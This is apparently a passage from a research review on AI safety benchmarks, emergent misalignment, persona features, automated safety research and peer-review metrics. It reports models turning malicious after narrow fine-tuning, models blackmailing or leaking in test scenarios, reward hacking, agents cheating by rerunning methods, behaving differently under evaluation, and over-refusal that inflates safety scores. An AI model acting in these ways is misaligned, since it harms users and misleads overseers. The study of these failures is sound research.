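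Petrova and Burden gave the top score only to responses that were both appropriate and helpful, which would hide some of this trade-off. They also used one judge for all 37 behaviors, which may have strengthened the general factor. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Human raters mostly agreed with Petrova and Burden's judge, with a correlation of 0.84 on 50 scenarios, but human ratings can have a halo effect too.

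For AI agents, which act through tools, there is even less sign of a common factor. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and two capability tests. Parallel analysis retained no factors, and the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. The first seven models tested had shown an apparent trade-off between recognizing harmless behavior and refraining from harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, that correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven of these models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

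### How much of it is capability?

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues showed that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They warned of *safetywashing*, in which developers present a more capable model as a safer one. Petrova and Burden cite TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as an example. They also note an exception, a benchmark of power-seeking in text adventure games that had a negative correlation with capability.

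Petrova and Burden's general factor correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability across 19 models. If capability affects the behaviors only through that factor, controlling for capability would lower the average correlation between behaviors from 0.54 to about 0.36, so capability would explain much of the pattern but not all.

A bigger problem is that some individual benchmarks can reflect reasoning ability as well as the behavior they are meant to measure. In one test of social bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

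An agent can also look safe because it is incapable. The benchmark AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails still gets a good safety score. Of the 18 agents, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score but was one of the weakest on a test of graduate-level science, although another weak model scored badly on safety. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, more capable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information.

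### One bad habit can spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this spread from one bad behavior to others *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned.

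Models in two control groups did not become broadly misaligned. One group was trained on secure code, and the other was trained on the same insecure code, but in response to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The broad misalignment therefore seems to depend on what the bad code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

The eight questions probably made the effect look larger than it is. On a broader set, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations between GPT-4o models trained on insecure and secure code, compared with 0.78 on the original eight questions. The paper suggests that the gap exists because the original researchers chose their questions after seeing results.

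In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. The effect also appeared when they rewarded wrong answers in reinforcement learning, although a reward contains much less information than a set of written examples.

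In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight bad behaviors separately to see which ones changed. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for the most affected model to 0.001 for the least affected. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

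The bad behaviors tended to increase together, but not by the same amounts. The misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change across the behaviors. Yet two trained models with the same rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they were furthest apart, four times what sampling error would produce. Training on insecure code left the rate on Betley's questions at zero but increased discrimination by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues ran each training setup only once. The most affected model also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so some of its errors may have come from reduced ability.

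The effect also depends on the model and the data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialized for programming. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless data about aesthetic tastes and on scatological data, and judged 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers misaligned, respectively. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that malice in the training data has spread to the model's other behavior.

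### A persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks these lists into features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of possible activations. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had increased after training on bad data, then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned.

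The strongest of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the *toxic persona*. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models improved their answers. The researchers propose that a model learns many kinds of characters from ordinary text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

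Narrow training also repaired behavior broadly. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

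But the toxic persona is not a general factor for all bad behavior. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas adding a feature linked to sarcasm did reduce accuracy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar split in a model trained on risky financial advice. The training raised the model's misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two ways of steering it toward honesty raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original, but lowered the misalignment rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

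### From cheating on tasks to other misconduct

Insecure code is an artificial example, but models often learn to cheat during ordinary training. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in the company's own reinforcement-learning environments could lead to broader misalignment. They reduced this effect with *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. Cheating implies less about the model's character when the instructions allow it, just as insecure code does when it is written for a class.

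*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication of both results in a simple open-source environment. In the same environment, the researchers also tried first training the model on synthetic documents meant to give it a belief that would stop the misalignment from spreading. Tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that a model could learn to cheat even when examples of cheating made up as little as 1% of its initial training data. Later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it beyond the original task.

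Bad behavior does not always spread broadly. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on programming problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but showed 0% misalignment on their main test. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that existing safety benchmarks were mostly poor at predicting which models reinforcement learning would make harmful. A sycophancy test was the best predictor, but it worked well in only one of three training environments.

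### Optimizing several safety benchmarks at once

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to train good behavior. The study covered ten failures, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's false belief), *jailbreaks* (helping with a disguised harmful request) and *prompt injection* (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

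The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks that measured the same failure. The researchers measured each gain as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. Closing half the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third gives 17%, while an ordinary average gives 34%. A method that left any benchmark at its starting level got zero.

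More than half of the 1,601 proposed methods mainly trained the model on example answers, and about a quarter used preferences between answers. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most methods used the target model's own output. The best method for sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from sycophantic activations and trained the model to imitate that copy. This method closed 26% of the gap overall, but 68% on one benchmark and 33% on another.

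For each failure, the highest-ranked method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and grades the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The chosen methods lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection and from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did just as well, at 5.4, so further gains on the benchmarks had not improved the Petri score. Most of the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

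Using several benchmarks was essential because improving the score on one did not reliably improve scores on related ones. When agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap on it, but −12% and 2% on two others. Three teams that each optimized one jailbreak benchmark also raised their scores on it, but their best methods had almost no average effect on related tests.

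The ten chosen methods reduced capability more than their passing results suggest. The researchers rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear drop on a test of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each of these drops was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven, though mathematics fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run.

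The agents' best methods also beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cheated in 39 attempts, most often by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but none of the chosen methods came from those attempts.

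The experiments on single failures don't show whether reducing deception, for instance, also reduces sycophancy. In two larger runs, teams of 12 agents spent a week working on ten safety problems at once, using Petri scores to measure progress. About a third of the attempts on a 32-billion-parameter model improved all ten, as did 62% on a 72-billion-parameter model. All ten can therefore improve together, but these runs don't show that improving one improves others, because the agents were rewarded for improving all ten.

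The main conflict was with helpfulness. This table compares the best accepted attempt on the smaller model with a higher-scoring one that the researchers rejected for over-refusal.

| Share of the gap closed | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Help with causing harm | 9% | 43% |
| Self-harm | 13% | 58% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 17% | 65% |
| Deception | 23% | 49% |
| Child safety | 38% | 31% |
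| Over-refusal rating (1 is best, 10 is worst) | 1.05 | 1.87 |

The rejected model did better on nine of the ten problems, including some, such as deception, that have no obvious connection to refusing. A model that refuses a request has little opportunity to behave badly in any way, so refusing more often can raise many safety scores at once and look like a general improvement in character.

### A changed disposition, or better behavior on tests?

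Higher scores on honesty tests could mean that a model has become more honest in general, or only in conversations that look like the tests. Researchers can check which is true by asking the same questions in a different setting.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on mixtures of insecure code and good chatbot answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When GPT-4o was told to write its answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code examples, the rate was 25%. The models had learned to behave badly in settings like those of the bad examples, so the standard questions missed this behavior. This could happen without the models recognizing that they were being tested.

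Training on good answers afterward worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 such examples, the misalignment rate was 0.41% even with the Python instruction, so this training changed more than the answers to the standard questions. Inoculation prompting was less reliable. Some models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking.

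Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether a model's pattern of answers can reveal that it behaves differently during evaluation. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes only on one type of harmful request. A model that is unusually safe on difficult items but unsafe on easy ones has an improbable pattern. Their method caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on selected items, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A model that was more cautious on every item could have a normal pattern, so detecting it required earlier results for comparison.

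The automated-researcher study provides some evidence of a real change, because gains carried over to unfamiliar benchmarks and to scenarios invented during the audit. In the larger runs, the researchers also rejected methods that made models more likely to notice they were being evaluated. But models could still be as aware of evaluation as they were before training, so they could have recognized the audit as a test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

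Activations can reveal changes that don't appear in a model's answers. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment rate was still zero. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming problems but passed the main misalignment test. But the researchers found this feature using models they already knew to be misaligned, so it may not detect other kinds of misconduct.

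## Do measures of research quality agree, and do they survive being rewarded?

In 1962 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that scientists judge a contribution to their field by its plausibility, originality and value. Its value depends on its accuracy, its importance to the rest of science and the intrinsic interest of its subject. Polanyi thought that strength in one of these could make up for weakness in another. Biology, for example, is less accurate than physics but studies more interesting things. Originality conflicts with plausibility, because a surprising result is harder to believe.

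In a 2019 review, Dag Aksnes, Liv Langfeldt and Paul Wouters used a similar list of qualities: soundness, originality, scientific value and value to society. They concluded that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but found no evidence that citations reflect the other qualities.

On either account, research quality is made up of separate parts, as socioeconomic status is, and those parts don't have to correlate. In practice, most of the measures people use do correlate with each other.

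### Thirty-nine ways to rank a journal

The best-known measure of a journal is its *impact factor*, the average number of citations in one year to the articles it published in the previous two. *A principal component analysis of 39 scientific impact measures* (Bollen, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2009) compared the impact factor with 38 alternatives for about 7,000 journals. Some measures used citations, and others used 346 million records of what people did on publishers' and libraries' websites.

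They concluded that scientific impact has several dimensions and that no single indicator can capture it. Their first component accounted for 66.1% of the variance and the second for 17.3%. But the 37 measures in the final analysis correlate at about 0.70 on average, so the first component must account for at least 71%. Their first component also contrasts usage measures with citation measures, when it should combine all the measures that correlate positively. The analysis probably subtracted averages from the correlation table first, which would remove much of what the measures share. A standard analysis would have found a general component about as strong as the one in AI benchmark scores.

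Part of that component may just reflect journal size, because many of the measures rise with the number of articles a journal publishes. Four of the five measures that agreed least with the rest were averages per article, including the impact factor, whose average correlation with the others was 0.59.

How well measures agree also depends on the source of their data. Usage measures correlated at 0.93 with one another, compared with 0.65 for citation measures. Bollen and colleagues infer that usage measures are more reliable, but the usage measures all came from the same logs and would share any peculiarity in them. When the researchers applied the impact factor's formula to usage instead of citations, the result correlated only 0.22 with the ordinary impact factor.

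### Citations and expert judgment in British universities

Britain assesses its universities' research through peer review. In the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels gave publications up to four stars, and each four-star publication later brought its university roughly £10,000 a year. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) compared these ratings with how many of each department's publications were among the 10% most cited in their field and year.

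| Field | Correlation of percentages | Correlation of totals | Typical change in a department's four-star total if citations replaced peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.89 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Physics | 0.86 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Clinical medicine | 0.86 | 0.98 | 15% |
| Biology | 0.69 | 0.98 | 32% |
| Computer science | 0.49 | 0.87 | 46% |
| History | 0.40 | 0.90 | 56% |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.96 | 33% |
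| Anthropology | 0.10 | 0.63 | 42% |

The totals correlate strongly because a large department has more of everything. Traag and Waltman simulated this by multiplying two unrelated percentages by the same department size, and the resulting totals correlated at 0.7 to 0.8. The percentages are therefore better evidence of agreement about quality. They agree well in physics and medicine but poorly in most of the humanities, partly because the citation database covered 95% of physics submissions and only 26% of history submissions.

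*The Metric Tide*, an official report from 2015, found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4 and advised that metrics should support expert judgment without replacing it. It compared single publications, whereas most earlier studies compared departments and found correlations of about 0.7.

The two measures agree better on departments than on single papers because averaging cancels much of the difference between a paper's two scores. Suppose that 5% of the variance in each measure lies between departments, that the measures agree perfectly on which departments are better, and that a paper's two scores correlate at only 0.25 within a department. The correlation is then 0.29 across all papers, but 0.92 across department averages if each department has 150 papers.

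Averaging doesn't guarantee this, though. If the correlation between the true department levels were only 0.6, the correlation for single papers would hardly change, at 0.27, but the correlation for department averages would be only 0.56. We therefore can't tell much from a weak correlation between papers about whether the measures agree on departments. A famous department's name might also attract both citations and stars, and this shared error would make the two measures agree more.

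Whether 0.86 is high enough depends on how well two REF panels would agree with each other. Nobody has that data, so Traag and Waltman simulated it. In physics, citations agreed with the panel about as well as a second simulated panel did. But their simulated reviewers make a separate random error on each paper, and real panels may also have preferences that affect many papers in the same way. Two real panels might therefore agree less than the simulated ones.

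Even in physics, switching from the panel's ratings to citations would have left Oxford with 22% fewer four-star publications and Portsmouth with 51% more. Without a third measure of quality, we can't tell which was more accurate. Traag and Waltman don't recommend the switch, because rewarding citations would also give people a reason to pursue them.

### Five scores that mostly reflect one

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks reviewers to score grant applications on each of five criteria, from 1 (best) to 9. If reviewers discuss an application, they also give it an overall score, which the NIH reports on a scale from 10 to 90. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, studied 123,707 applications, of which 71,651 had overall scores.

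| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Change in overall score per point, other criteria equal |
|---|---|---|
| Approach (the research plan) | 0.84 | 7.6 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Environment | 0.44 | −0.2 |

The criteria all correlate positively with one another, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.75. Together they explain 74.8% of the variance in the overall score, but the approach criterion alone explains about 71%. Career awards at the National Cancer Institute follow a similar pattern. According to *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award*, the overall score correlated at 0.78 with the research plan and 0.49 with the environment.

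Good scientists may really write better plans and work at better institutions. But the same reviewers gave the criterion scores and the overall scores, so a halo effect could produce the same table. *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results* (2013) reports that in evaluations of research teams, experts' scores on different criteria correlated with one another, and nearly all of them had about the same correlation with any given citation indicator. If the experts had been judging clearly different qualities, some scores should have tracked citations better than others.

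Scientists also show a halo effect when they judge reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), authors rated matched pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They scored the favorable reviews about one point out of five higher for understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness, although they had nothing to gain by it.

### How reviewers combine their scores

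Machine-learning conferences publish many of their reviews, so researchers can study how reviewers' separate scores relate to their overall verdict. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analyzed 75,859 reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. Contribution accounted for 47% of the three scores' power to predict the rating, followed by soundness and then presentation. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) examined the two previous years and also found that the rating correlated most with contribution and then with soundness.

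Reviewers at a 2017 conference on computational linguistics seem to have used their scores differently. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes the scores' correlations with the overall recommendation as 0.59 for substance, 0.42 for clarity, 0.08 for originality and 0.01 for soundness. The reviewers may still have cared about errors, since soundness scores could not predict much if nearly all the papers got similar ones.

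The ICLR reviewers gave a paper little credit for excellence on one criterion if it was weak on the others. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 if the other two scores were 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 if they were 3 or 4. This is closer to a rule that every criterion must be met than to a weighted sum.

Reviewers also differed in how they weighed the criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* estimates that 16% of acceptance decisions would change if the conference calculated every rating from the reviewer's own three scores using one common rule. Some reviewers may have had good reason to depart from that rule, such as a flaw that none of the criteria covered. In 2016 another conference, now called NeurIPS, replaced its single score with four so that reviewers would evaluate the papers and area chairs would weigh the scores, according to *Design and Analysis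 of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017).

### Two reviewers, two opinions

A bigger limit on all these scores is that reviewers often disagree. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports that two reviewers' scores for the same abstract at a computational neuroscience conference correlated at only 0.161. Each abstract had about nine reviews, and by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of nine would correlate at 0.63 with the average of another nine. Most conferences can't get that many reviews per submission. *DeepInstructor* (2026) reports that 34% of reviewer pairs at ICLR gave a paper the same rating and 20% differed by four points or more.

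NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees' quality scores correlated at 0.546 after an adjustment for harsh and lenient reviewers, according to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021). Figures in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) imply that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2021 experiment had a similar result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) found that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected by chance.

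Much of this disagreement may be error specific to individual reviewers, which adding reviewers would reduce. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) looked for systematic biases in scientists' ratings of published papers, such as those related to gender, country and journal prestige. These biases explained little of the variation in ratings, so personal taste may matter more.

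Reviewers agree more after discussion, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. At ICLR, disagreement fell by 9–10% after authors replied and reviewers read one another's reviews. The replies may have cleared up misunderstandings, or reviewers may have moved toward their colleagues' opinions. In data from Kargaran and colleagues, 72% of the reviewers who raised their overall rating in 2025 changed none of their other scores, which makes it less likely that they had reconsidered a particular quality of the paper.

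Citations provide a rough outside check on the quality scores. Among papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, the scores correlated at 0.22 with the logarithm of later citations, compared with 0.051 among accepted papers. A weak correlation among the top scorers doesn't show that the scores failed to pick out good papers.

### Paying for publications

These correlations don't show what happens when high scores bring money or promotion. In the early 1990s, Australia began to distribute some research funding by the number of publications each university produced. In 2003 Linda Butler reported that Australia's share of the world's indexed scientific publications had risen by 25% in a decade, while its rank in citation impact had fallen from sixth to tenth among eleven countries between 1988 and 1993. Butler blamed funding formulas, used nationally and within universities, that counted publications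 with little regard for their quality.

In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström repeated the analysis with longer data series and came to the opposite conclusion. In their data, Australia's output and citation impact both improved after the reforms. They also struggled to find the decline when they reconstructed Butler's data. The timing also counts against Butler's explanation, because 1988 to 1993 covers only the beginning of the policy. But the later improvement doesn't prove that the policy helped, since nobody knows how Australian research would have developed without it.

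Average citations per paper and total citations can also move in different directions. If a country publishes 25% more papers and the average paper gets 10% fewer citations, its total citations rise by 12.5%. Whether that is a success depends on what the extra papers cost and whether anyone needed them.

Inflating citations is easier than doing good research. After a 2010 university reform, Italy made promotion in many fields depend on reaching thresholds for publications and citations, including self-citations. Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich (2019) calculated what share of the citations to each country's papers came from that same country. Italy's share rose sharply after the reform and became the highest of the European countries they compared. They think the most likely explanation is that Italian scientists cited themselves more and formed groups whose members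 cited one another.

The national figures can't distinguish these two practices from more innocent changes. For example, a paper with Italian and foreign authors counts as Italian, so more international collaboration would also raise the share. But Italy had comparatively little such collaboration, and the timing of the rise fits the new incentives.

### How bad methods can spread without cheating

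Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed in 2016 how rewards for publication could make methods worse even if every scientist is honest. In their model, laboratories differ in how much effort, e, they put into each study. If W is the chance of detecting a real effect, the chance of a false positive is

W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

More effort therefore leads to fewer false positives but also fewer studies. A laboratory with effort e starts a new study in a given round with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

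Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true and W is 0.8. A careful laboratory with an effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 5% and completes 0.625 studies per round. It gets 0.078 positive results per round, and 36% of them are false. A careless laboratory with an effort of 1 has a false-positive rate of 67% and completes one study per round. It gets 0.68 positive results per round, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them are false.

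In the simulation, old laboratories close and new ones copy the methods of those with the most publications. Effort falls over time and false discoveries become more common. When Smaldino and McElreath added replication studies and penalized laboratories whose results failed to replicate, the decline slowed but did not stop.

The model assumes that careless work is faster and that journals favor positive results, so some decline follows from its assumptions. For real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath looked at reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and power had not improved in about fifty years despite repeated warnings. This fits their claim that rewards can override good advice, but the model predicts that methods get worse, and the data show only that they did not improve.

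### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

Language models make some signs of careful work easy to produce. In 2025 Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported that complex writing used to go with a better chance of publication, but went with a worse chance among papers probably written with a language model. A reviewer who learned to trust sophisticated prose on older papers would now often be misled.

*AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Checking the references could have caught these, so they suggest that some authors and reviewers didn't check. The 51 papers are only about 1% of those accepted, and a false reference doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong. Thais and colleagues also point out that some AI systems now optimize explicitly for acceptance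 at conferences. If such a system can try many versions of a paper, it can search for features that reviewers overrate.

AI reviewers could make that search much less work. How well they agree with people depends heavily on the model. On 50 ICLR papers, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that one model's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score, while another's correlated at −0.01. With so few papers, the first figure is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.41 to 0.77.

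Consistency is a poor guide to which AI reviewer to trust. *Learning What Evaluators Value* also compared two older models with human reviewers of the 2024 conference. GPT-4o's criterion scores predicted its overall ratings much better than people's scores predicted theirs, leaving about a quarter as much variance unexplained. But given the same three criterion scores, GPT-4o's typical overall rating differed from the human one by about a point on a ten-point scale, and Llama 3.1's differed by about 2.3 points. These figures measure only how the models combine scores, so a model could match people perfectly on them and still misjudge whether a proof is sound.

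### Assessment without numbers

Many institutions have responded to the problems with metrics by using fewer of them. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment asked them not to judge individual scientists or articles by a journal's impact factor. The main Dutch research funder has endorsed the declaration and also bars applicants from giving citation counts for their work as a whole, though they may give them for single publications. New Zealand has cancelled its national evaluation of research quality.

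Denissen, Sijtsma and van der Aalst (2026), in *Towards a more informed and balanced use of scientific performance metrics*, consider this an overcorrection. They defend even the *h-index* as a limited but useful summary. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each, so a scientist whose six papers have 327, 53, 21, 8, 4 and 0 citations has an h-index of 4. They argue that publications and citations are necessary for scientific performance but not sufficient, and that written accounts of a scientist's achievements are harder to compare and verify. Language models strengthen the argument about written accounts, because anyone can now use them to produce a polished account of their achievements.

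Denissen and colleagues suggest that evaluators could look at metrics first and then examine the work. But Traag and Waltman warn that reviewers tend to echo metrics, so evaluators' opinions may add little independent information if they have already seen the citation counts. It would be safer to have evaluators read the work and record a judgment before they see the metrics.

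## Can AI safety research be judged well enough to automate it?

If AI systems improve faster than people can find ways to keep them safe, one response is to have AI systems do the safety research. But somebody has to score that research, both to train the system and to decide whether to believe its results. Anthropic had its automated researchers work on failures such as deception partly because public benchmarks for those failures already existed. No benchmark shows whether a very powerful model will behave well once it can do serious damage, and its developer can't safely release it to find out.

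Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without intending to deceive. One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an AI-written paper has 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 9 of the obvious errors and 1 of the subtle ones. If training eliminates errors like the ones they caught, the next paper has 1 obvious error and 9 subtle ones, and the same reviewers would catch about 2 of them. The number of errors has halved, but the number reviewers find has fallen by four fifths, so the improvement looks larger than it is.

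Another reason is that a safety assessment combines many results that may share a mistake. Suppose five studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If half of each study's risk comes from one assumption that they all make, that chance is about 1 in 20. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their training, and they could produce far more studies than anyone could check for shared sources of error.

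### What people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In *number-go-up* work, people mainly check whether a precise measure improved. In *normal science*, they check ideas against experiments or, in mathematics and logic, formal proofs. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy and speculation about the future, they have to rely on thinking and arguing.

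Carlsmith considers number-go-up work the easiest to evaluate. He thinks people have a good record with normal science, whether experimental or proof-based, but a much weaker one with conceptual research, where they agree less and their progress is less clear.

Much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, looks like normal science to Carlsmith, so he is more optimistic about automating that part. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways of judging conceptual work. For example, they could study whether a model that does well on tasks people can check also does well on harder-to-check ones, and how far AI assistants can help people judge work beyond their own expertise. Carlsmith doubts, though, that such help would enable average online workers to evaluate new work in string theory.

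A model that gives true answers and one that gives answers people find convincing will look the same on questions that people judge correctly. To tell the models apart, researchers need questions that people usually misjudge but whose correct answers the researchers know.

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic even about the experimental part. An experiment might show that a model told the truth in 1,000 test conversations, and anyone could repeat it. But researchers would have to judge whether the model would still tell the truth when it had a lot to gain from lying. In most sciences, later results correct bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. With a powerful AI model, researchers might not discover and correct a bad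 judgment until after its release.

How much this matters depends on how well researchers can predict real behavior from experiments. They could test this on older models by using only the safety results to predict how each model behaved after release, then checking those predictions against what happened. Accurate predictions would support Carlsmith's optimism, although they would concern ordinary failures rather than the catastrophic ones that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

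### Which proposals do experts prefer?

Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether AI models can make this decision for safety research. A model sees two proposals and predicts which one an experienced safety researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. It had derived most of the questions from real research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety provided the reference judgments. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

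Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a colleague from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the discussions, the figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when the researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. In those cases, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons, it was 68%.

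For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a researcher had strong confidence in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. These are unusually clear cases, so experts would probably agree much less about a typical pair.

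The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the others were all within the range expected from guessing. The best of 19 models guessing at random would also score about 60% on average, so this result alone is weak evidence of skill. Better evidence is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and that it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

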